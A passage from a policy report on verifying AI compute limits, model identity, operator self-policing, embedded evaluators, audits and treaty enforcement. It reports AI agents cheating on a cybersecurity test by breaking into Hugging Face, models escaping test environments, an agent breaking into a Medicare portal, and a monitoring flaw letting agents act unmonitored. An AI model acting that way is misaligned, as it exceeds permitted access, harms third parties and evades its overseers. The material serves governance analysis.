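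Better algorithms weaken both the rule and the checks. Suppose a new method gives the same capability for a tenth of the operations. The forbidden run at the example facility then takes four days instead of 41, and inspectors need about 30 spot checks in 41 days instead of three to have the same chance of catching it. They could manage that many, but if the rule still forbids only runs above 10^26 operations, the new run is legal and they would have no violation to report. The parties would need a way to lower the limit, and each reduction would bring more sites under inspection.

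### Is the model in use the one that passed?

A safety standard for deployment requires a different check, on the model's identity. This check begins at the evaluation, when the developer commits to the model's parameters and code with a hash. The evaluators may also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer who sees them can train the model to pass, and questions about weapons may be classified. At the May workshop, a speaker from OpenMined described technical ways to run such a test without giving the evaluators the model or showing the developer the questions.

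Once the model is in service, there are several ways to check its identity:

- The chips can use confidential computing to sign a statement that they have loaded the model with the agreed hash. The organisers of the May workshop warn that this gives limited protection against someone who can physically attack the chip, and that it is generally not yet practical for the largest models.
- The operator can log its answers, and inspectors can recompute a random sample. As with missing chips, they would need about 3,000 checks to detect a false share of 0.1%.
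- The operator can supply a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical proof that a particular model gave a particular answer, without revealing the model. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* cites a cost of about 800 seconds of GPU time for one proof with a model of 13 billion parameters. At that rate, 3,000 proofs would occupy 28 chips for a day. The largest models would need considerably more.

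Proving which version of a model is running may be the first kind of workload verification to enter regular use, because it would show developers whether an employee or an intruder had tampered with their model. According to the workshop's organisers, this seems feasible with current methods, and Anthropic has publicly committed to building a prototype that signs a model's answers to tie them to its parameters. A tool called Kimi Vendor Verifier already checks services that run an open model, but it works only because anyone can download the model and compare the answers, so the developer of a secret model would need a trusted outsider or trusted hardware.

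A match does not mean that the model is safe. The evaluators may have missed a danger, and the same parameters can behave differently with other instructions or tools, so the commitment should cover everything that shapes the answers. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says states could verify compliance with safety evaluations now or in the near future. Scher and Thiergart are more cautious. They think simple versions of these checks will be available soon, but that today's chips may not withstand attack by a powerful state, and that the science of evaluation is too young to establish many of the properties that matter.

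### What could work now, and how long the rest might take

The easiest claim to check is that a facility is switched off. If the operator shuts down the example facility, inspectors can read the electricity meter, disconnect the racks and seal the switches, and satellites can detect heat. None of this requires access to models or code. Nobody seems to have published a trial of this as a treaty check, but it needs only ordinary equipment. Inspectors should insist on disconnecting the racks, because even one megawatt could run 700 chips.

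Such a check would suit a temporary halt to AI development, which *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests governments should be able to coordinate. The check does not help with a facility that has to keep serving customers.

For those facilities, *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* proposes interim measures such as slowing the connections between chips and regularly wiping their memory. Its author guesses that developers would need at least a year to find training methods that work under these limits, if they could find any, and that governments could use the time to develop stronger measures. The guess does not hold if AI systems are already speeding up the research.

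| Tool | Time estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration of a device that hashes a cluster's traffic | A few months for a small team | Cankaya and colleagues |
| Monitoring devices outside the chips | Possibly several months of focused work | Harack and colleagues |
| Interim limits on training | About a year to put in place | *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* |
| New security features inside chips | Several years before enough chips have them | Harack and colleagues |
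| Verification of rules on data-centre computing as a whole | Not possible today, possible after five years of serious effort | Harack and colleagues |

The shorter estimates are mostly for single devices and the longest is for a complete system, so they don't necessarily conflict. A tap that works in a laboratory after six months would still have to survive attacks by the intelligence agencies of both sides, and workers would then have to install it on every relevant cable. All the estimates are judgements by people who work on these tools but have little experience of building them to draw on. The five years also count from the start of a serious effort, and the participant's report from Berkeley describes a field that is still tiny and short of money and engineers.

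## Self-policing among operators

Tools for checking what chips compute are mostly still in development, and no AI facility has to admit a rival state's inspectors. For now, only the people who work at the example facility know what it is doing. Other governments have to rely on the operator, its home state and its competitors to keep it within the rules.

This kind of self-policing can take several forms.

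- A state applies its own law to its own people. *Failing to learn from inspections* calls Antarctica a "self-policing continent" because the states that work there apply their national laws to their own activities. Article VIII of the treaty treats inspectors the same way and leaves them under their own state's jurisdiction.
- Peers review each other. Engineers from one company visit another company's plant and tell its managers what they found wrong.
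- An association sets rules for its members and can expel a member that breaks them.
- An operator reports its own failures to a regulator, to the people they affected or to the public.

National law is a weak check when the state benefits from a breach. Russia, for example, presents the Akademik Karpinsky's survey as science, and no one else can rule on it. Companies also have a reason not to police themselves, since doing so costs money and causes embarrassment they could avoid by keeping quiet. Two industries have nevertheless policed themselves for more than thirty years.

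### Tour operators in Antarctica

Seven companies founded the International Association of Antarctica Tour Operators (IAATO) in 1991, the year the Antarctic Treaty parties adopted the Environmental Protocol. It now has more than 100 members, including nearly all the companies that take tourists to Antarctica. They have carried roughly 120,000 people a year in recent seasons. Some private yachts and a few other operators have not joined.

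IAATO's main rules limit how many people go ashore. A ship with more than 500 passengers may not land anyone. Smaller ships may have no more than 100 passengers ashore at a time, with at least one guide for every 20. Members book landing sites through a shared schedule so that two ships don't arrive at once, and visitors have to clean their boots and stay about five metres from penguins. The treaty parties adopted the same landing limits in 2009, but by the mid-2020s these had not become binding because some governments had not approved them. IAATO's members were already following the limits, which is a good argument for self-policing, since an association of companies can act while governments wait for each other.

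A company that wants full membership must first carry an association-approved observer, who watches how it runs its landings. Established members also receive observers occasionally, and expedition leaders file a report after each visit. If a company breaks the rules, the other members can put it on probation or vote to expel it. An expelled company could still sail to Antarctica, since governments grant permission. But it would lose its place in the shared schedule, its part in the association's emergency plans and a membership that customers and travel agents look for.

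The members also need each other. When the cruise ship Explorer sank off the Antarctic Peninsula in 2007, another cruise ship picked up everyone on board. A worse accident, or a scandal over wildlife, could lead governments to restrict the whole industry.

It is less clear how well the rules work ashore. *Tourists' Non-Compliant Behaviours in Antarctica*, a field study of four landing sites along the Antarctic Peninsula, recorded breaches of the treaty parties' visitor guidelines at a rate of 1.63 per minute, or almost 100 an hour. With 100 passengers ashore, the most that IAATO allows, that would be about one breach per person per hour. The researchers compared their findings with reports from treaty inspections and from IAATO, and concluded that the findings cast doubt on the accepted view of compliance.

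Many of these breaches were probably minor, such as a tourist standing a little too close to a penguin, and four sites are a small sample. Still, the gap is easy to explain, because the expedition leader who files the report works for the operator and supervises the guides who should have prevented the breaches. Treaty inspectors visit too few places to correct the reports.

IAATO therefore seems better at enforcing limits that other members can see being kept or broken. The shared schedule shows where each ship is going, and members know how many passengers it carries. It is harder to check what each tourist does ashore, just as it is harder to find out what the chips at the example facility compute than to count them.

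### Nuclear operators after 1979 and 1986

In September 1977, a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators misread what was happening. They recovered in time, but nobody made sure that other plants learned from the incident. Eighteen months later, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators there made a similar mistake, and part of the reactor core melted.

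A presidential commission urged the industry to set and police its own safety standards. Before the end of 1979, the American utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which reviews each plant roughly every two years:

1. A team of about 20 people, some of them on loan from other utilities, spends around two weeks at the plant.
2. The team watches the staff at work, for example in the control room and during repairs.
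3. It discusses problems with the plant's managers and presents its findings to the company's chief executive.
4. INPO gives the plant a grade from 1 (the best) to 5, and the chief executives hear at a yearly meeting how the plants compare.

INPO does not publish the reports or the grades. It wants to hear about small failures before they become large ones, and engineers will admit less if they expect their admissions to appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. Chief executives still have to face their peers, and Joseph Rees, a political scientist who studied INPO, thought this pressure was effective. He called his book about the industry *Hostages of Each Other* because an accident at one plant could ruin every operator.

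The utilities also have money at stake in each other's performance. If an accident costs more than the plant's own liability insurance covers, American law requires the owners of all the other reactors to contribute, with a cap of more than $150 million per reactor. The utilities' mutual insurer, which covers damage to the plants themselves, requires its customers to belong to INPO and considers INPO's grades when setting premiums. A bad review can therefore raise a utility's premiums even though the public never sees it.

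A regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, backs up INPO. It keeps its own inspectors at every plant, can see INPO's reports and can close a reactor. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, peer pressure worked much better once the plant could not reopen without the regulator's consent. INPO had criticised the plant for years, but too little had changed. In 1987 the regulator found that operators had been sleeping in the control room and ordered a shutdown. INPO then sent the company's board a harsh letter about the company's management, and its leaders left soon afterwards.

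After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, operators from East and West founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow in 1989. Almost every company that runs a commercial nuclear plant belongs to it. Its teams carry out similar reviews, which are also confidential, but no global regulator or insurer backs WANO. A member that ignores its advice mainly risks the disapproval of other members and of its own government. The Japanese company that ran Fukushima was a member when a tsunami struck the plant in 2011. WANO's reviews had focused more on how well staff ran a plant than on whether its design could survive such a wave. WANO afterwards widened the reviews and increased their frequency to about one every four years.

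American nuclear plants became much more reliable after 1979. The average reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and less than one a year by around 2000. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the regulator also became stricter, and the two effects are hard to separate. Both INPO and the regulator missed severe corrosion at Davis-Besse, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten through most of the thickness of the reactor vessel's steel lid.

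Confidential reviews help an operator who wants to improve, but they are a weak basis for an AI agreement because a foreign government can't rely on a report it isn't allowed to read. INPO could keep its reports from the public partly because the regulator had access to them. Rival states would need to give the same access to someone they both trusted.

### Resident evaluators at AI companies

AI developers have nothing like the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large developers founded in 2023, shares safety research and information about threats, but it is not known to send members to inspect each other.

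In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, pledged to bring in independent evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly endorsed the idea, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). These resident or "embedded" evaluators would work inside the company with about as much access as an employee. They could watch a model's training and speak to staff, whereas earlier evaluators had mostly tested models shortly before release.

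OpenAI and Anthropic had both just had serious failures. OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Anthropic's Claude models had escaped from test environments and entered outside organisations' systems, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

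Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first resident evaluator and will pay for the work directly. Tom's Guide points out that the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that resident evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, and this seems to be the kind of arrangement they opposed. Anthropic acknowledged that there are no settled standards for access, reporting or funding, and said it was discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

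In October, Anthropic gave employee-level access to six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and compared the arrangement to bank examiners. Jacob Krell, a security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, replied that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, and that six people would spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents. For comparison, the United States once kept thirty inspectors at Votkinsk to watch the outside of a single missile factory. John Strand, who owns a security firm, called the news the best he had seen all week because companies rarely give outsiders this much access voluntarily.

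A small team can still find important weaknesses. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to examine how OpenAI monitors its own agents. They found several, including one that agents could have used to take hundreds of actions unmonitored, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had fixed all those that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed.

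In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms differ considerably.

| Assessor | Subject | Length | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Four months, six people | OpenAI approves which staff they may speak to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not stated | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
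| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own tests of its models' behaviour | Six weeks | No public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Not stated | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

The pilots that Apollo Research and Transluce have agreed with OpenAI look useful. Apollo's researchers will study training, testing and internal use, and Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses their right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of their work. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information from their reports, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* likewise promises independent findings for both the company and the public.

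Critics mainly object that these terms fall short of the "employee-like access" that Altman promised in September. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who says that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee without prior approval approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a truly independent investigation would not let OpenAI decide so much of what it covers.

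OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen them, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. This is reasonable for a first attempt, which no law forced the company to make. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements on the whole but objects that none of the four assessments examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules and keeps its promises. More access alone would not resolve this objection. The assessments also don't set out to account for the company's computing, so a hidden training run would be outside their scope.

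OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two wrote in a public post, reported by CNBC, that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Evaluators who depend on employees to point out blind spots will learn less if those employees fear for their jobs.

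Even with better access, AI evaluators would still be working out what to measure, whereas nuclear reviewers know fairly well what a safe control room looks like. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, who says it is very hard to learn much from test results about settings outside the test.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary agreement on AI safety at the White House. The companies agreed to work with independent auditors and to stop their systems from hacking into other systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls* (2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight, including internal and external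 audits and scrutiny by company boards, and says the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding.

No court can enforce the accord, though Trump compared it to a constitution and praised the executives for their "tremendous self-policing". Critics told CNBC that letting the industry write its own rules is like asking the biggest banks to prevent a financial crisis.

The accord had no detailed timetable until 3 December, when officials met the companies and agreed on dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the following:

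- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It is also to announce how it will put internal controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum internal standards for these controls. They will also "aim" to have an independent committee of the board review compliance.

None of these deadlines had passed in early December, so it was too soon to say whether the companies would keep their word. OpenAI had made a start. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company says its November agreements support its commitments under the accord. Anthropic had arrangements with METR and Accenture. But a safety evaluator may study one question for six weeks, while an auditor has to judge whether the company as a whole is keeping its rules.

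A board committee could help, because directors can demand documents from managers and dismiss a chief executive. Peach Bottom's owners changed their management after INPO wrote to the board. But directors owe their first duty to the company, and they may be slow to report a failure that would lower its value.

### The pledge that Anthropic withdrew

Companies can also police themselves by making promises that the public can hold them to. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and describes it as the first of its kind. The company pledged to develop more powerful models only with stronger safeguards, and to pause if it could not provide them. More than 16 developers later committed to safety plans of their own.

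In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge to pause. The news site Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic's decision is easy to defend from its own point of view, because if one company stops while the others continue, the most careful developer falls behind and the world may be no safer. But the pledge no longer applies when competition is close, which is when the company would most need it. Rivals and governments also learned that a developer can rewrite such a promise whenever it becomes hard to keep.

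A joint pledge would hurt each company less, because none would fall behind the others, but it would need some way to check that everyone had really paused. The Decoder reports that, besides voluntary measures, Amodei has called for mandatory testing by outsiders and for a government agency with the power to block or withdraw dangerous models, modeled on American aircraft inspection.

### A breach reported twelve weeks late

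On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one government institute, then broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. There it retrieved public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

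| Date in Australia | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff first see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness | 88 |

OpenAI sent the email to an address meant for tips from the public, and the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials did not hear of it for another nine days. The government therefore added some delay, but OpenAI had known for at least 29 days before it wrote. OpenAI said in the email that the agent had read parts of program files and settings and created a small test file. The company said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

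OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information". The company promised immediate notice in future and said it would check its agents' tests back to November 2025. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that the company admitted its first responses "fell short". Kwon also said OpenAI would support laws that make such reports compulsory.

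Services Australia appears to have begun its investigation only after reading the email, so without self-reporting the government might not have known about the breach. But self-reporting depends on operators looking for incidents, and OpenAI found this one only because the Hugging Face affair had led it to review its records, which covered billions of runs.

Even an operator that knows about a failure has to decide whether to admit it. Suppose that reporting costs the operator R, that being caught in a cover-up costs H, and that the chance of getting caught is p. If it cares only about these costs, it reports when:

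R < p × H, or p > R ÷ H

If the penalty for a discovered cover-up is 30, as in the earlier inspection game, and the penalty after an honest report is 10, the operator reports only if the chance of discovery is above one in three. If the penalty after an honest report is 3, that threshold falls to one in ten. A regulator can therefore get more reports by treating honest operators leniently, punishing concealment heavily or making discovery more likely. Leniency has a limit, since an operator that faces no penalty for its failures has little reason to prevent them.

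In the 83 days before OpenAI sent its email, the example facility could have completed two training runs of 10^26 operations. A secret training run would also have no victim like Services Australia, which could at least examine its own portal once warned. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that European rules, British practice and an American order that has since lapsed all relied on developers' own compute figures. None of these governments had an independent technical way to check the figures or find runs that developers left out.

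### How much assurance an audit gives

An audit can range from a few weeks of tests to a permanent search for deception. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes four AI Assurance Levels, so that readers of an audit know how much it can establish.

| Level | Length | What auditors can see | What they could still miss | Estimated readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
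| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Models through a restricted connection, some company documents | Any deliberate concealment | Now |
| 2, moderate | Months or more | Parts of the models' workings, samples of logs, computing records, staff interviews | Undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Several years | All models and relevant staff, with continuous monitoring | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Possibly early 2027 |
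| 4, very high | Continuous | As above, with tamper-evident records, tests of the hardware and visits at short notice | Completely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

The estimates date from January 2026 and depend on substantial investment. Brundage and colleagues recommended the first level for all advanced developers and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They called the third very difficult at best and the fourth infeasible at the time.

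At the first level, auditors mostly rely on what the company tells them. They might report that three weeks of tests found no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At the second, they repeat some of the company's own tests and compare its written policies with what staff do, but still assume that nobody is actively deceiving them. At the third, they can examine any part of the company and also keep accounts of its computing, which should expose large hidden runs. Brundage and colleagues accept that a very suspicious outsider still would not rely on such an audit when the stakes were very high.

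The fourth level is the only one designed for such an outsider. It is meant to detect cheating by a rich and determined company, even in fairly small training runs. Several independent teams would visit facilities at short notice, interview staff and take sample chips apart to look for tampering, while other specialists would try to defeat the monitoring system. The company would also have to tolerate rewards for employees who report computing missing from the accounts. Brundage and colleagues suggest this level for checking an agreement between the United States and China, and expect governments would have to be involved.

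The fourth level needs the same tamper-proof hardware and trusted network devices as a treaty, so it can't serve as a substitute for them.

OpenAI's November agreements seem to fall mostly between the first two levels. The assessors see unreleased models and some internal records, but each works on a narrow question. Anthropic's arrangement with METR gives wider access, though six people would struggle to examine everything. Accenture would not qualify for the third level, which requires that someone other than the audited company pay the auditors.

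Operators should be able to afford audits. Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that a first-level audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a second-level audit $1 million or more, and the third and fourth levels several million dollars a year. If the estimate for smuggled chips is a fair guide to prices, the 70,000 chips in the example facility cost $2.5–3.5 billion, so even the most expensive audit would add a fraction of one percent. It is harder to find enough auditors who understand the technology and aren't hoping for a job at the company they audit. Brundage and colleagues propose waiting periods before people can move between auditing firms and the companies they audit, and a body that audits the auditors, as American accounting already has. They also want auditors to assume the worst when a company withholds information without a good reason.

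### Which conditions hold for AI operators

The tour operators and nuclear companies had several advantages that made self-policing easier. AI operators share only some of them.

| Condition | Antarctic tour operators | American nuclear operators | AI operators in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reputation | Yes | Yes, with shared accident costs | In part |
| Few members | Fairly few, and nearly all belong | Few, and all belong | Six signatories, with important companies outside |
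| Costly expulsion | Yes, though members can still sail | Yes, because insurance depends on membership | No |
| Outside threat | Governments could restrict tourism | A regulator can close plants | Lawsuits and investigations, but no federal licence to lose |

AI companies share a reputation to some extent. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in September, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times. But one company's scandal may send customers to its rivals. American utilities in 1979 were mostly regional monopolies, so a utility in Ohio could send an engineer to help a plant in Pennsylvania without losing customers. An engineer from OpenAI who spent two weeks inside Anthropic would learn secrets that the two companies compete on.

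Competing operators would have good reason to report each other's cheating, such as a secret training run, but would rarely see evidence of it. Companies that supply the industry may know more. Nvidia can see who buys its chips, and a company that rents out chips knows how many a customer uses and for how long. But these suppliers earn money from the customers they would have to report, so they would probably need legal protection or a legal duty to report.

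Membership is another weak point. The accord's six signatories do not include Amazon or Microsoft, which own many of the largest data centres, or any Chinese developer. A rule that applied only to signatories would give operators a reason not to sign. IAATO can tolerate a few non-member yachts because one yacht does limited damage, but a single facility the size of the example could train a dangerous model.

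The biggest gap in self-policing is probably the lack of a threat of expulsion, because AI operators have no association whose membership they need. Governments and insurers could change that. Brundage and colleagues suggest making audits a condition of government contracts and clarifying how insurance covers AI risks. If a company needed a good audit to get insurance or sell to governments, losing its auditor's approval would hurt its business. Chip makers could also refuse to supply companies that failed audits, although competition authorities might object if rivals used such a system to shut each other out.

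The threat of government action has grown since the summer. California sued OpenAI in November over 80 alleged incidents, according to ITPro. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, has begun investigating AI developers, and Australia plans an AI safety law for 2027. But NPR interpreted the September accord as a sign that no federal regulation was coming for now. Companies therefore have reason to avoid another embarrassing failure, but less reason to accept auditors who could halt their work.

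WANO offers some hope for cooperation between rival states, since Soviet and Western operators founded it together before the Cold War had fully ended. They could do this because both sides feared another Chernobyl and neither gained from the other's accidents. American and Chinese developers may have a similar interest in keeping AI agents from escaping, and could compare safeguards and report incidents without revealing their best models. Secret training runs are harder to address through this kind of cooperation, because the operator and its government may both want the run to succeed.

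## Getting compliance without a sovereign enforcer

If an operator and its government both want a secret training run to succeed, only other states can stop them, and those states have no court or police force to call on. Most treaties have this weakness, yet governments usually comply with them, typically for one or more of four reasons.

- Reciprocity. A party keeps a rule because the others would drop it if they caught that party cheating. American inspectors could live beside the Soviet factory at Votkinsk only as long as Soviet inspectors could live in Utah.
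- Reputation. A government that cheats will find it harder to get other agreements, even on unrelated subjects.
- Domestic law. Once a legislature has turned a treaty into national law, the country's own courts and officials enforce it against companies. Scher and colleagues cite the American law of 1998 that applied the Chemical Weapons Convention to firms in the United States.
- Loss of shared benefits. Membership brings something that a cheat could lose, such as a vote on Antarctica's future or, in an AI agreement, access to chips.

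When a government runs the project itself, domestic law is little help, and the other parties have to rely on the remaining three.

These can work, though slowly. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed new early-warning radars only at the edges of a country, facing outward. Moscow claimed for years that this one was for tracking satellites. Washington replied that it would not conclude a new treaty on long-range missiles until the radar was gone. Nobody forced the Soviet government to comply, but in 1989 it admitted that the radar broke the treaty and agreed to dismantle it. The dispute lasted six years even though satellites could photograph the building. In that time the example facility could complete more than fifty training runs of 10^26 operations.

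### Are breaches mostly mistakes or mostly cheating?

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, scholars of international law, argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that states are generally inclined to obey treaties for three reasons. Governments negotiate the terms and sign only what suits them. Officials follow the rules by routine, because reassessing whether each obligation still serves the state's interests would take too much effort. Most governments also feel they ought to keep their word.

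When a state breaks a treaty, Chayes and Chayes look first for an innocent cause. The wording may be unclear, the state may lack the money or staff to comply, or it may need more time. Punishment fixes none of these problems, and it burdens the states that impose it, so they seldom use it. Chayes and Chayes recommend open reporting, clearer rules, practical help and persistent questioning.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996). They accepted that most states comply and that punishment is rare, but thought this might only mean that most treaties ask for little. They called a treaty deep if it makes states act very differently from how they would have acted without it. Each party to a deep treaty has more to gain by cheating while the others comply, so the penalty for cheating has to be larger. A good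 compliance record under shallow treaties is therefore not evidence that states would comply with a deep one without punishment.

This is hard to test, because states avoid deep treaties they don't expect to be able to enforce. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is probably the best case of a fairly deep treaty that worked, and it used both approaches. A fund helped poorer countries replace the chemicals, and members could not trade those chemicals with countries that stayed out. When Russia admitted in the mid-1990s that it could not stop production on time, other parties found money to close its plants and restricted its exports in the meantime. But industry was already developing substitutes, which made cheating less attractive than it would be in AI.

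Antarctica mostly fits Chayes and Chayes's account. Leaking fuel tanks and missing annual reports look like neglect or lack of money, and reminders and help are sensible remedies. The ban on military bases was shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense, since neither superpower had much use for a base there. The Akademik Karpinsky case is harder to fit. Chayes and Chayes would point out that the line between research and prospecting is unclear, but confusion about the rules wouldn't explain broadcasting a false position.

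A duty to report AI accidents is fairly shallow, because most governments would like to hear about them, but a limit on training is deep if it forbids what the leading developers are already doing. Clear wording still matters, because operators could disagree in good faith about how to count 8-bit operations. Scher and colleagues avoid this by counting either the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so switching to 8-bit numbers never lowers the total. But better definitions would not stop a government that is willing to break the limit to get ahead in AI.

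### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose that a party gains G by cheating, that the others detect it with chance p, and that it then loses S. It expects to lose p × S, so it complies if:

pS > G, or S > G ÷ p

S is everything the party loses if it is detected, including the forbidden run if the others stop it. In the earlier inspection game, an operator that was caught lost 30 instead of gaining 10, so S was 40 and a 25% chance of detection was just enough to deter cheating.

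The table applies this to the 41-day run at the example facility, using the chance that a random visit falls within the run.

| Average visits a year | Chance of a visit during the run | S must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 90 × G |
| 1 | 11% | 9 × G |
| 12 | 74% | 1.4 × G |
| 27 | 95% | 1.05 × G |

To deter a violation with yearly visits, the penalty has to be about nine times the prize, assuming inspectors recognise every violation and the other parties always act on the findings. If inspectors recognise only one violation in five, the penalty has to be about 45 times the prize. If they recognise every violation but there is only an even chance that the other parties will act, it has to be about 18 times the prize.

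Reciprocity can supply part of S without anyone imposing a penalty. Say that the agreement is worth B a year to each party, and that the others would abandon it for good if they caught one cheating. A party that values next year's benefit at a fraction d of this year's would then lose:

S = dB + d²B + d³B + … = B × d ÷ (1 − d)

If d is 0.9, S is 9B. With yearly visits, the expected loss is 0.11 × 9B, or about B, so reciprocity alone would deter a party only if the agreement was worth at least as much to it each year as the whole prize for cheating. With monthly visits, the agreement would need to be worth only about 15% of the prize each year. Better detection can therefore sustain an agreement whose benefits are modest.

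### If a lead in AI looks decisive

A government may believe that whoever builds the most capable AI first will stay ahead, for example because the AI will speed up further research. This belief raises G, since the government then expects a permanent advantage rather than one lasting a few months.

It also makes a later penalty worth less. Trade sanctions that start a year after the run are little threat to a state that expects to be able to ignore them by then. If w is the chance that the lead puts the cheat beyond the reach of any penalty, the condition becomes:

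p × (1 − w) × S > G

With yearly visits and w at 50%, the penalty S has to be 18 times G. With w at 90%, S has to be about 90 times G, and at 100% no penalty is large enough. Reciprocity weakens for the same reason. A government that expects the race to end soon puts little value on the later years of an agreement. If that lowers d from 0.9 to 0.5, S falls from 9B to B.

The belief can have these effects even if it is false. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, which suggests leads have been short so far. But a government might cheat because it fears its rival believes in a decisive lead and is already cheating.

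The parties would therefore do better to stop a forbidden run than to punish it afterwards, because stopping it also denies the state the lead it expected to protect it. Stopping a run requires detection within weeks and a response that the parties have already agreed. The Antarctic parties did not formally discuss the American inspection of 2020 until sixteen months later, and in that time the example facility could have finished eleven runs.

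### The rules an agreement would need

Seven norms would close most of the gaps that the Antarctic and chemical treaties have left.

- Standing consent to entry. Each party agrees in advance to admit inspectors, so a visit needs no fresh permission. In Scher and colleagues' draft, inspectors might have to be able to reach every large cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. A platform 50 hours from port by ship would fail this test, and so would a satellite.
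- No interference with remote observation. The parties let each other's satellites and sensors watch their facilities. Andersson Sundén and colleagues, who found such clauses only in bilateral treaties, think that one in a multilateral AI treaty would be new and useful.
- Complete declarations. A blank entry counts as a breach and leads to an inspection. Under the same draft treaty, governments would update their chip registers at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips.
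- Published findings. Inspectors can keep trade secrets out of their reports, but every party should learn whether they found a breach and whether anyone obstructed them.
- A duty to answer. The inspected state has to respond to an alleged breach by a fixed date. It can ignore mere advice, as Norway proposed for Antarctica.
- Protection for whistleblowers. Employees need a secure way to reach the inspectors, and some would need a new job or a safe country to live in.
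- An agreed response to refusal. The parties decide beforehand what happens when inspectors cannot get in.

The response to refusal is probably the most important, because without it nothing enforces the other six. In the strong version in Scher and colleagues' draft, the operator must switch off any chips that inspectors can't be sure are doing only permitted work, and inspectors check that they stay off. The example facility would lose 2.4 × 10^24 operations for each day of argument with its chips off, so its operator would have a reason to let the inspectors in quickly.

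### What the other parties could withhold

| Response | How soon it would hurt | Main weakness |
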